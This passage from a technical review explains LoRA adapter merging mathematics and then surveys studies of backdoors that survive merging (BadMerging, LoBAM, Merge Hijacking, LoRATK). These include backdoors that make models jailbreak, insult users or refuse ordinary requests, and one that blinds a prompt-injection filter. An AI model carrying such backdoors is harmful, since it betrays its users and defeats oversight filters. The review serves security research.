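for any invertible r by r matrix P. The choice of P has no effect on the module by itself but changes what happens when somebody adds its factors to another module's. An extreme case is P = −1 times the identity matrix, which reverses every sign in the file. Averaging the factors of a LoRA with those of its sign-reversed copy gives A = 0 and B = 0, so merging a module with an exact equivalent of itself can delete it. A product-wise average returns the original module. *CopRA* proposes choosing P to minimise an upper bound on the gap between the two kinds of merge, thereby lining up one module's factors with the other's before adding them.

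### What the common merging rules add up

The simplest way to get the product-wise sum is concatenation. It stacks the A matrices on top of each other and sets the B matrices side by side. Each B then meets only its own A:

[B₁ B₂] · [w₁A₁ stacked on w₂A₂] = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the user chose. The price is size, because the ranks add up: two modules of rank 16 make one of rank 32.

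Because each layer's multiplication is linear, adding the modules' outputs gives the same result as concatenating the modules with the same weights, without building a new file. In each layer, the server computes B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x separately and adds both to Wx. This equivalence holds only inside the layers, so averaging the final predictions of two complete models is a different operation, in which each model runs without the other's changes.

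A user who wants a small file can compress the product-wise sum with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r. *Latent Merger* (2026) treats this as a strong baseline for merging at a fixed rank. Compression can still lose much of the sum. In the two-by-two example, the sum consists of two equal pieces, so a rank-one version loses half of it.

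Other rules change the numbers before adding them. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) is designed to stop modules from cancelling each other. It first sets the entries with the smallest magnitudes in each task vector to zero. At each position, it then chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the entries with that sign. If three modules have entries of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 at the same position, the positive total is larger, so TIES averages 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4, while a plain average of all three would give about 0.13.

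DARE (drop and rescale) sets random entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps half of them, an entry of 0.04 has an equal chance of becoming 0 or 0.08, so its expected value remains 0.04. The rationale is that many fine-tuning changes are redundant, and sparser modules interfere with each other less often. A user can apply DARE before a plain sum or before TIES.

Both rules compare or delete individual entries, which makes sense for BA but is doubtful for A and B separately. Reversing the signs of both factors leaves BA unchanged, so the sign of an entry in A has no meaning of its own, and a vote on it can reflect chance in training. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) makes the related criticism that TIES addresses inconsistent values but may overlook misaligned parameters.

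*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* introduces KnOTS, which works on the products. It places the full updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ side by side and applies one SVD to both, which gives B₁A₁ = UΣV₁ and B₂A₂ = UΣV₂. It then merges V₁ and V₂ and multiplies UΣ by the result. Entries in the same position of V₁ and V₂ refer to the same output direction, so comparing them is more meaningful. This alignment matters when a rule such as TIES trims entries or chooses signs. It makes no difference to a plain weighted sum, because UΣ(λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂) equals λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂.

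### What the software computes

PEFT's merging function offers eleven ways to combine LoRAs. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, some work on the factors and others on the products.

| PEFT option | What it combines | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Products, by concatenation | Sum of the ranks |
| svd | Products, then compresses the sum | Largest rank, unless the user sets another |
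| linear | Factors | Same as each module's |
| ties, dare_linear, dare_ties, magnitude_prune | Factors, after trimming or dropping entries | Same as each module's |
| The same four with "_svd" added | Products, after trimming or dropping entries, then compresses | Largest rank, unless the user sets another |

The default is "svd", but Hugging Face warns on its reference page for version 0.20 that this option does not support the two-byte number formats people usually use to run language models. The example on that page loads the model in one of these formats and selects "linear".

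PEFT's "linear" is also not quite the formula that Zhang and colleagues wrote down. The code appears in ParagEkbote's *Integration of merge-kit into PEFT* (2024), a public discussion among users and maintainers. It multiplies both factors of each module by the square root of the weight. For two modules this gives

w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + √(w₁w₂)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each module's own term therefore has the weight the user asked for, but the cross terms are larger. With weights of 0.5 in the two-by-two example, every cell of the result is 0.5. The square roots also keep the formula from matching the product-wise result when the modules share A, as it otherwise would. If A₁ = A₂ = A and both weights are 0.5, the formula gives B₁A + B₂A, which is twice the product-wise result.

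Negative numbers also have no real square root. According to the PEFT 0.18 release notes, mirrored on SourceForge, merging worked only with positive weights before that version added support for negative ones.

AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* documentation describes negative weights as the way to unlearn a skill, but its default rule for LoRA multiplies both A and B by the weight, so the module's own term is multiplied by the weight squared. With normalisation switched off, a weight of −1 gives that term a coefficient of +1, and the merge adds the module that the user meant to remove. AdapterHub also provides an option that follows Zhang and colleagues in negating only B, and another that adds the products and compresses the result.

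Research papers also differ in what they combine. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* uses "task arithmetic" on LoRAs to mean adding the factors, while Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) uses it to mean adding the products. For TIES, *Latent Merger* trims the factors and then concatenates them, which differs from PEFT's "ties". *The Missing Coefficients* averages the factors unless it states otherwise. Scores for "task arithmetic" or "TIES" in different papers may therefore come from different calculations.

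### How much the cross terms cost

Zheng and colleagues measured the difference. For each of three sizes of vision model, they trained one LoRA for each of the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used, then merged all eight with each method. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Vision model | Base model | Factor-wise merge | Product-wise merge | Separate LoRA for each task |
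|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.1 | 62.4 | 74.1 | 88.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 89.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 93.1 |

In the smallest model, adding products instead of factors raised accuracy by 11.7 points. The gain was 19 points on recognising traffic signs but only 2 on a dataset of general scenes. In the largest model, the average gain was 4.1 points. TIES also did better with products, scoring 73.1% in the smallest model compared with 62.2% with factors.

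By comparison, elaborate rules for adding products made little difference. KnOTS scored 75.4% in the smallest model, 1.3 points above the plain product-wise sum. So the first thing to find out about a LoRA merge is whether it added factors or products. *LoRA Merging with SVD* similarly reports that cross terms degrade factor-wise merges and that the product-wise sum keeps its advantage when compressed into a small file.

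Cross terms are only part of the problem. Even without them, the merged module in the smallest model kept about 65% of the improvement that separate LoRAs made over the base model.

### Why the effects of two modules roughly add

Product-wise addition is exact for the weights, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The usual explanation for why arithmetic works anyway is that fine-tuning makes small changes. Near the base weights θ_pre, the output f is approximately

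f(θ_pre + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ_pre) + ∇f · τ₁ + ∇f · τ₂

where ∇f describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each weight. Each module contributes a separate term, so their effects add. The approximation uses the same ∇f for both modules, which is why they need the same base model. It leaves out terms that involve τ₁ and τ₂ together. Those shrink faster than the main terms: halving both modules halves their separate effects but reduces the joint effect to about a quarter.

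A toy network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. Module 1 adds 0.1 to the first weight, and module 2 adds 0.1 to the second. For an input of 1, each module alone raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and together they raise it to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, close to the 1.2 that adding the two effects would give. If each module adds 1 instead, adding the effects would give 3, but the network outputs 4. A transformer's attention multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys, so if one module changes the queries and another changes the keys, their changes also multiply. No method of merging files can remove this interaction, because it arises when the model runs.

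Small weight changes are a reason to expect the modules' effects to add, but they don't ensure that each skill survives. On inputs from task 1, module 2's effect might add perfectly to module 1's and still spoil the answers. Users want weight disentanglement, which means that the merged model behaves as if only module 1 were present on inputs from task 1, and like the base model on inputs from neither task. In one layer, module 2 has no effect on an input x if B₂A₂x = 0, which is certain if A₂x = 0.

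*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) tries to bring this about by restricting, before training, the input directions that each LoRA may use, so that one task's data produces less response from another task's module. This improved merging on eight datasets. For existing LoRAs, the method uses a restricted A and finds the B that best reproduces the original product, though this may make the module worse at its task.

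This advice conflicts with the case for shared starting values. Equal A matrices eliminate the cross terms in factor-wise addition, but they also make both modules respond to the same features in every input. Modules that respond to different features interfere less in a product-wise sum but produce larger cross terms in a factor-wise one. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), which also uses a weighted sum of products, cites earlier evidence that closely aligned LoRAs merge poorly. In the two-by-two example, the modules are perpendicular, but cross terms still corrupt the factor-wise merge.

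*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* trains the modules in a linearised version of the network, where their effects add exactly instead of approximately. The method was motivated by the finding that merges of small modules performed considerably worse than merges of fully fine-tuned models. This finding is at odds with Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that small modules suit arithmetic because they alter fewer parameters. A LoRA trains few numbers, but the product of its two factor matrices generally changes every entry in the weight matrix, and its low rank doesn't limit the size of the change.

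### Recent tests of LoRA merging

One reason even product-wise merges fail is that LoRAs differ in magnitude. Zheng and colleagues found that LoRAs for different tasks vary more in magnitude than fully fine-tuned weights do, and that merges did worse as the variation grew. If one LoRA's entries are ten times as large as another's, their sum points almost entirely in the first LoRA's direction. Lee (2026) likewise reports in *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* that merging rules designed for fully fine-tuned weights can perform worse on LoRAs.

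Zheng and colleagues' remedy first adjusts the modules slightly to make them closer to perpendicular. It then separates the length of each column of BA from its direction, adds the lengths and the directions separately, and multiplies the two sums, so a large module no longer dominates a small one. They tested it on T5-base with LoRAs for eight tasks from GLUE. The base model averaged 75.7, a plain product-wise merge 77.4, and the separate LoRAs 84.6, so the plain merge kept only about a fifth of the improvement. On MNLI, the plain merge scored 55.2%, below the base model's 56.5%, although the LoRA for that task scored 82.7% by itself. The remedy raised MNLI to 75.8% and the average to 80.9.

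In these tests, each question called for only one skill. Users often merge modules because they want both skills in one answer, and the evidence that this works is mixed. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined LoRAs for such tasks by concatenating them with optimised weights. On mathematical word problems solved by writing code, this beat other ways of merging models by an average of 43% and training on mixed data by 12%.

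Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LoRA Fusion Support Cross-Domain Tasks in Cloud-Edge Collaboration?*, got a much worse result. They used a language model to write multiple-choice questions that need knowledge from two fields, such as the humanities and the social sciences, and had people check samples for errors and for questions that one field alone could answer. For each of three pairs of fields, they merged LoRAs from the two fields with three existing methods. In seven of the nine cases the merged model did worse than the base model, and in the other two it did only slightly better.

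Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting updates. When two LoRAs act along the same direction, their changes can cancel. Weakening the conflicting parts before merging improved results by up to 3.8%. But their set-up may also have contributed to the failure. They trained each LoRA on a cut-down copy of the model, to imitate training on phones and other small devices, and then padded it with zeros to fit the full model. Each LoRA was therefore trained on different weights from the ones it was later added to, which breaks the condition of a shared starting point.

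## A backdoor as one term in the sum

Merging multiplies every number in a module by the same coefficient, so it scales a backdoor along with the skill that came with it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, express this by splitting the task vector of a poisoned model into a clean part and a backdoor part. With b for the backdoor part,

τ_poisoned = τ_clean + b

If an operator adds the poisoned module to some clean ones, the merged model is

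θ_merged = θ_pre + (λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …) + λτ_clean + λb

where the terms in brackets are the clean modules. The operator chooses λ by testing the skill, and the same number sets the strength of the backdoor.

For LoRAs, this equation describes product-wise addition. A factor-wise average would shrink b further and add cross terms. The studies below all add differences between complete weights, so their merges have no cross terms.

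### Whether the two parts are separable

Anyone can write a vector as the sum of two others, so the split is useful only if each part controls its own behaviour. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on image models. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x of a model with weights θ, their hypothesis is that

f(x; θ_pre + τ_clean + b) = f(x; θ_pre + τ_clean) when x has no trigger
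f(x; θ_pre + τ_clean + b) = f(x; θ_pre + b) when x has the trigger

This is the weight disentanglement described in the previous section, with triggered inputs treated as a separate task. The backdoor part should affect only triggered images, and the clean part should affect only ordinary ones.

Abdelraheem and colleagues backdoored the image model CLIP on three datasets, using a visible patch, faint noise or a slight warping of the image as the trigger. They estimated b by training each backdoored model a little further on triggered images, and took the rest of the task vector as τ_clean. They then compared the full model with models that contained only one of the two parts. On the inputs matching each part, the predictions mostly agreed over a wide range of coefficients, which supports the split for common backdoors in image models. But this way of estimating b requires images that contain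 the trigger, which a user who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have.

### The backdoor vector

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define the backdoor part by a subtraction. They fine-tune one model on poisoned data and another on clean data for the same task, and call the difference the backdoor vector:

b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The base weights cancel, as in the contrasts between fine-tuned models described earlier. Adding b to the clean model at full strength reproduces the backdoored one. *LoRATK* applies a similar idea to language-model adapters. When Pawlak and colleagues added b to a clean CLIP model with increasing coefficients, accuracy on ordinary images was stable while the ASR rose sharply. A user who tunes the coefficient on clean examples would therefore see no sign of the backdoor at any setting.

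A backdoor vector contains more than the backdoor, however. Pawlak and colleagues compared task vectors from different training runs on the same image task, CIFAR100, and measured an average cosine similarity of 0.56, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector about 93% as long as either. Much of b may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, unless the clean and poisoned runs share their random choices.

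### Dilution: an illustration

The hotel's email sorter from the first section shows why averaging can disable a backdoor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adapter files an email as an enquiry if its score is above zero and as a complaint if it is below. A certain complaint scores −5, and the backdoor adds 8 if the email contains the trigger word. The poisoned adapter alone gives −5 + 8 = +3 and misfiles the complaint. If the hotel averages this adapter with nine clean ones that also score the complaint at −5, the backdoor adds only 8/10 = 0.8. The score is then −4.2, and the merged adapter files the complaint correctly.

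| Coefficient of the poisoned adapter | Score with the trigger | Filed as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.2 | Complaint |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | Complaint |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | Complaint |
| 0.7 | +0.6 | Enquiry |
| 1.0 | +3.0 | Enquiry |

The score rises steadily with the coefficient, but the label flips all at once, at 5/8, or 0.625. Other complaints would have different starting scores and flip at different coefficients, so the ASR over many complaints would climb steeply across a range of coefficients. Complaints without the trigger word stay at −5, so clean accuracy doesn't change.

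The table assumes that the other adapters do not react to the trigger. A more general version is

score = s₀ + λg + (λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + …)

where s₀ is the base model's score for the triggered input, g is the backdoor's push at full strength, and each h is the push from the clean part of a module. If those other pushes added up to 4.5 in the average of ten, the score would be −4.2 + 4.5 = +0.3 and the backdoor would fire after all. They could equally well push the other way.

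The illustration also assumes that a tenth of the backdoor vector gives a tenth of the push, although a neural network is not linear in its weights. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the error. For a model that lies a fraction α of the way from one fine-tuned model to another, its internal features differ from the same mixture of the two models' features by at most

α(1 − α)K‖δ‖²/2

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and K is the greatest curvature on the path between them. Averaging ten models puts the result a tenth of the way from the average of the nine clean ones to the poisoned one. There α(1 − α) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at the halfway point. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit, so the straight-line picture is most reliable for a small backdoor among many clean modules and least reliable for an enlarged one.

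### Why simple backdoors fade and BadMerging persists

Real merges of image models show the same fading. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one poisoned CLIP model with nine clean ones for the same task, so each had a coefficient of 0.1. When the poisoned model had a simple *BadNets*-style backdoor, triggered by a fixed pattern, the merged model's ASR was 0.20% on CIFAR100 and 0.26% on ImageNet100, two photograph datasets with a hundred classes each.

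Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, had already found that ordinary backdoors fail when models for six different image tasks are merged. Merging with a coefficient of 0.3 reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* backdoor from 100% to 4.99% on CIFAR100 and 1.09% on ImageNet100, compared with 0.18% and 0.28% for clean merges. They attribute the failure to the small coefficient. Their own attack, also called BadMerging, still had an ASR of 98.14% on CIFAR100 and 99.98% on ImageNet100 after the same merge. Average accuracy in the CIFAR100 experiment was 76.39%, compared with 76.51% for a clean merge.

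The next table gives the ASR in per cent for both kinds of backdoor. The first row comes from Zhang, Chi and colleagues, and the others from Pawlak and colleagues. Every merge contains one poisoned model, and all the models are image classifiers.

| Models merged | λ | BadNets, CIFAR100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 | BadMerging, CIFAR100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, different tasks | 0.3 | 4.99 | 1.09 | 98.14 | 99.98 |
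| 6, different tasks | 0.2 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 99.92 | 99.89 |
| 6, same task | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 34.94 | 96.95 |
| 10, same task | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 27.29 | 84.01 |

BadMerging persists because its trigger exploits a weakness that the base model already has. This trigger raises s₀ in the formula above, so even a small contribution from the poisoned module is enough. The attack also trains the poisoned model so that the backdoor works over a range of coefficients. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together in the six-task merge on CIFAR100. The special trigger without a backdoor in the weights had an ASR of 18.2%, the special training with an ordinary trigger had 21.76%, and the two combined had 98.14%.

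Part of BadMerging's success therefore comes from the special trigger itself rather than the poisoned module. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues merged only the clean models for the other tasks, the trigger already changed 96.44% of predictions on CIFAR100 pictures to the attacker's class. Adding a clean CIFAR100 model made the merge much more resistant, which explains the 18.2%. The proper baseline for an audit is a clean merge that receives the same trigger, because comparing a poisoned merge with an untriggered one would attribute the trigger's whole effect to the backdoor.

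The attack can also affect tasks that come from someone else's model. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned a CIFAR100 classifier, and the merged model's ability to read traffic signs came from another person's clean model. When the trigger was in the picture, the merged model mistook other signs for a stop sign 99.06% of the time.

### What the other modules contribute

The attack's success depends on the clean models as well as the coefficient. With λ = 0.2 and five clean models, BadMerging's ASR on CIFAR100 was 34.94% when the clean models were also for CIFAR100, but 99.92% when they were for other tasks. Clean models for the same task push a triggered picture towards its correct class, while models for other tasks have little effect on that classification. Their task vectors are almost perpendicular to the poisoned one. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity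 of 0.042 between the vectors of different tasks.

The small effects of added clean models can still accumulate. Zhang, Chi and colleagues kept the coefficient at 0.3 and varied the number of tasks in the merge. BadMerging's attack success rate was 100% with two tasks, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. The poisoned model's coefficient didn't change, so the decline must come from the added clean models.

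Adding a second backdoored vector can make the first backdoor more effective. Pawlak and colleagues call the effect of one vector on another vector's backdoor "backdoor transfer", which is positive if adding the second vector raises the first backdoor's ASR and negative if the ASR falls. In their image models, transfer was strongly positive between backdoors that differed only in the random seed or in the trigger's position, and weaker between backdoors with different target classes or tasks. Defences that subtract a backdoor vector rely on negative transfer.

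Transfer can also work in only one direction. A small amount of a *BadNets* vector strengthened a BadMerging backdoor, but a BadMerging vector did not strengthen a *BadNets* backdoor. A vector for a smaller trigger patch also helped a backdoor with a larger patch much more than the reverse. Cosine similarity cannot explain this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The formula for the score allows it, because vector 2's response to trigger 1 and vector 1's response to trigger 2 are separate quantities.

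Pawlak and colleagues used positive transfer to combine several backdoor vectors into a stronger one. In the average of ten models, combining the vectors raised the ASR of the *BadNets* backdoor from 0.20% to 12.23% on CIFAR100 and from 0.26% to 29.45% on ImageNet100. With five clean models instead of nine and a coefficient of 0.2, the ASR reached 100% on both datasets, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The combined BadMerging vector had an ASR of at least 97% even in the average of ten. Dilution therefore does not guarantee protection against a simple trigger if the attacker has strengthened the backdoor in advance.

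### Small modules and enlarged backdoors

The size of the backdoor part matters too, and an attacker who trains a LoRA starts with a small one. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the BadMerging attack on a larger CLIP model. Full fine-tuning moved the poisoned model's weights 129.37 from the base model, and a rank-8 LoRA moved them 5.30. After merging with five clean models, the attack success rate was 98.56% with full fine-tuning and 57.33% with the LoRA. The attack still often worked at a distance 24 times smaller, perhaps because its trigger relies partly on the base model's own weakness.

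The LoBAM attack enlarges the backdoor part and leaves the skill at its normal size. In the formula, this raises g to make up for a small λ. Across three sets of image tasks, the ASR was between 96% and 100% for models merged by plain averaging, task arithmetic or TIES. It was lower, between 74% and 86%, with AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each model from unlabelled data.

Yin and colleagues also tried scaling up everything instead of only the backdoor part, and the ASR fell below 1%. They conclude that the scaling has to be selective. But their formula multiplies the complete weights, including the base model's, which would probably damage any model. The test is therefore weak evidence about scaling up a whole module while leaving the base model unchanged.

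### Language models

All these results come from image classifiers, and Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether backdoor vectors behave the same way in language models. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, tested merges of language models. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Llama-3-8B, one each for recognising paraphrases (MRPC), judging whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and detecting hate speech in tweets. They poisoned only the paraphrase model, so that a trigger in the input made it print a fixed word instead of an answer. They then merged the three models by task arithmetic. The table gives the results in per cent.

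| Attack | ASR on MRPC before merging | ASR on MRPC after merging | Accuracy after merging: MRPC | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| BadNets | 100 | 0 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| BadMerging | 0 | 0 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| LoBAM, weaker | 100 | 0.4 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100 | 100 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 100 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

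The simple backdoor disappeared after merging, as it had in image models. BadMerging did not work on Llama even before merging, so its failure is not evidence of dilution. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BadMerging's training method does not suit models that generate text. The stronger version of LoBAM survived but ruined the merged model's accuracy. Even before merging, the poisoned model answered none of the ordinary paraphrase questions correctly, so any user who tried it would have rejected it.

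Merge Hijacking likewise enlarges the backdoor part, but first trains it on several tasks so that it depends less on any one of them. After merging, the trigger worked every time on all three tasks, including the two whose models were clean, and the ASR stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. With three other merging methods, the ASR ranged from 91.8% to 96.8%. The attack weakened when the poisoned model's share of a three-model merge was small, but the ASR was still high at one fifth. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack also worked in merges with public models, including one that NVIDIA had trained for mathematics.

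On MRPC, the ASR rose steeply with the enlargement, as the illustration predicts. It went from 0% at the lowest setting to 55.6% and then 99.6% at the next two, while accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 75.4%. On the other two tasks, the ASR was 100% at every setting. Different starting scores could produce this difference between tasks, but it is unclear why the poisoned model's own task needed the most enlargement. The attacker cannot increase the enlargement indefinitely, because accuracy on QNLI fell to 69.8% at the highest setting, a loss that an ordinary test would catch.

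## Backdoors carried by useful language-model adapters

In *Merge Hijacking* and the attacks on image models, an attacker publishes a poisoned model and somebody else merges it, using coefficients the attacker can't control. With LoRAs, the attacker can do the merging before publishing. They download an adapter that is good at some task, add a backdoor module to it and upload the result. They can test the merged file first to check that neither the skill nor the backdoor has weakened. Dilution of the backdoor then protects only users who merge that file with others.

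Liu and colleagues studied this attack in *LoRATK*. Its main advantage for an attacker is that merging produces infected adapters with little training. Users want adapters for many purposes, and in role-play alone every fictional character may need its own. Training a backdoor into each one would take a separate training run and often suitable data as well. With merging, the attacker needs only one or a few backdoor modules for each base model, and can add them to any compatible adapter that others have shared. Many people run such adapters on their own computers, where no company filters the replies.

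### One backdoor module, many adapters

Liu and colleagues trained clean LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning (eight tests), medical examination questions and short programming exercises. They also trained backdoor modules for three planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse (jailbreaking), insulting the user, and refusing ordinary requests.

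They then compared several ways of putting a skill and a backdoor into one adapter. In a plain merge, the backdoor module modifies the same matrices as the task LoRA. In a feed-forward-only merge, it modifies only the feed-forward layers, the part of each transformer block that processes each position in the text separately. Both merges add the products BA, so they contain no cross terms. The other two methods need a new training run for every task. The table gives accuracy and ASR in per cent, averaged over the planted behaviours and five types of task LoRA, which differ in the matrices they modify.

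| Method | Commonsense accuracy | ASR | Medical accuracy | ASR | Coding accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task LoRA | 87.53 | – | 65.03 | – | 43.70 | – |
| Plain merge | 85.86 | 55.33 | 60.17 | 84.83 | 18.56 | 96.43 |
| Feed-forward-only merge | 84.82 | 95.83 | 62.68 | 98.00 | 34.87 | 99.60 |
| Training on task and poisoned data together | 87.44 | 99.70 | 64.88 | 99.56 | 16.88 | 100.00 |
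| Training the task LoRA further on poisoned data | 41.28 | 99.83 | 23.62 | 99.73 | 10.55 | 99.93 |

The base model scored 70.38% on the commonsense tests. An adapter with the feed-forward-only backdoor raised that score by 14 points, about 84% of the improvement that the clean LoRA made.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from task LoRAs that modify only the query and key attention matrices. Merging the backdoor into these LoRAs lowered their average accuracy from 86.71% to 75.89%. When the planted behaviour was refusal, it fell to 57.63%, well below the base model's accuracy. Such LoRAs are rare. Four other types account for 789 of the 796 public LoRAs that Liu and colleagues counted for this base model. Across those four types, accuracy averaged 87.1% with the backdoor and 87.7% without it, a difference few users would notice.

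Plain merging kept some planted behaviours much better than others. With task LoRAs that modify the query and value matrices, the attack success rate (ASR) after a plain merge was 100% for jailbreaking, 11% for insults and 14.5% for refusals. The feed-forward-only merge raised the ASR for insults to 93.5% and for refusals to 96%. The jailbreaking figure is hard to interpret because any reply that did not match a refusal counted as a success, and the results include no ASR for clean task LoRAs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the trigger may not have caused all the jailbreaking successes.

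The strength of the modules also affected the backdoor. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues halved the coefficients of both modules in a feed-forward-only merge, which lowered the ASR from 91.43% to 66.63% and raised accuracy from 84.89% to 86.65%. Averaging dilutes modules in the same way. Raising only the backdoor module's coefficient to one and a half times its normal value lowered accuracy to 70.57% and the ASR to 70.99%. The steady rise in the earlier hotel illustration therefore holds only up to a point, perhaps because scaling a module up far enough starts to damage the model's output in general.

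### Where the attack costs more

Accuracy fell most on coding, where the feed-forward-only merge lowered it from 43.70% to 34.87%. A user who also tested the original adapter would probably notice this loss of a fifth. Liu and colleagues report no coding score for the base model, so it is unclear whether the infected adapter was still worth installing. The loss was smaller with a backdoor that responded to a combination of three triggers instead of any one of them, with coding accuracy at 40.72%.

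Role-play performance declined less. A LoRA that imitates a television character scored 26.79 on a role-play benchmark when clean and 26.16 after a feed-forward-only merge. The merged adapter had an attack success rate of 96.40%.

Changing the base model made a larger difference. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the same kind of merge lowered medical accuracy from 60.00% to 42.22% and coding accuracy from 34.30% to 14.45%, although the ASR was about 99% on both. These losses would make it hard for an attacker to offer either adapter as an improvement. On the commonsense tests, accuracy fell from 86.18% to 80.54% and the ASR was 82.36%.

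On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the skill survived but the average attack success rate (ASR) was only about 20%. The ASR was about 98% for task LoRAs that modify the feed-forward layers, where the backdoor module also had a larger coefficient, and about 1% for the other four types. A variant that places part of the backdoor in the attention matrices reached about 98% overall. For task LoRAs that already modify every attention matrix, this variant amounts to the same merge as the feed-forward-only method. Yet in one coding experiment, where both had an accuracy of 55.07%, the ASR was 98.99% for the variant and 1.17% for the feed-forward-only method. The low Qwen figures may therefore come from an error or an unstated difference in the merges, so they are weak evidence that the model resists the attack.

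Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once. The differences between base models are too large to attribute to chance, but small differences between methods could easily change in a second run.

### Where the backdoor sits

Liu and colleagues chose the feed-forward layers after testing which parts of a backdoor module were needed for the attack. They trained a module on all the large matrices in Llama to make the model insult users. They then divided the module into five parts: the four kinds of attention matrix and the feed-forward matrices. They tried all 30 ways of deleting between one and four parts. The attack success rate was 100% in the 15 cases that kept the feed-forward part and 0% in the 15 that deleted it.

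The feed-forward-only merge works partly because a task LoRA that modifies only attention matrices never changes the same matrix as the backdoor module, so neither can cancel the other's weight changes. Their effects still combine when the model runs. This separation can't be the whole explanation, because the attack success rate on the commonsense tests was still 95% when the task LoRA also modified the feed-forward layers.

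Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found the same kind of layer by a different method. The adapter in this study is a security filter for the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B. It labels each message as harmless or as a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model disregard its instructions. The backdoor makes the filter label prompt injections as harmless when they begin with a trigger phrase.

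Lelle used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's intermediate numbers while it runs and measures how the output changes. The steps were as follows:

1. Run a clean adapter on 30 triggered prompt injections and save the outputs of one kind of matrix in four consecutive layers.
2. Run the poisoned adapter on the same inputs, but substitute the saved numbers at those places.
3. Count how often the backdoor still works, then repeat with other layers and other kinds of matrix.

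Without any substitution, the backdoor worked on 73.3% of these inputs. Substituting the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix, about two thirds of the way through the model, reduced this rate to 3.3%. For another feed-forward matrix, the lowest rate was 10%. For the attention value matrix, the rate never fell below 46.7%, whichever layers Lelle chose.

The last feed-forward matrix had the greatest effect, but poisoning changed a less influential matrix more. The last feed-forward matrix was 1.87% larger on average in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, while the less influential matrix was 2.91% larger. A search for the largest weight changes could therefore point to the wrong matrix.

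The patching experiment compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned adapter and tested only one kind of attention matrix, but its result agrees with Liu and colleagues' ablation, which used a different model family, planted behaviour and method. Together, the two results make the feed-forward layers a sensible first place to look for a backdoor when an adapter modifies both the attention and feed-forward layers.

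A backdoor does not need the feed-forward layers, however. Liu and colleagues also used a mixture of commonsense and poisoned data to train LoRAs that modify only the query and value matrices, and these had an attack success rate of 100%. Rejecting every adapter that modifies the feed-forward layers would miss such backdoors, and it would also exclude at least 558 of the 796 public LoRAs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

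### How few poisoned examples are enough

Lelle's main experiments measured how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Lelle added copies of prompt injections, with the trigger at the front and the wrong label, to a clean training set of 546 messages. The test set contained 116 messages, 60 of them prompt injections. The table gives the ASR in per cent for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures for 15 and 20 poisoned examples in the smaller model, and for 5, 10 and 15 in the larger one, are averages of three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

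| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| 15 | 31.1 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 100.0 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

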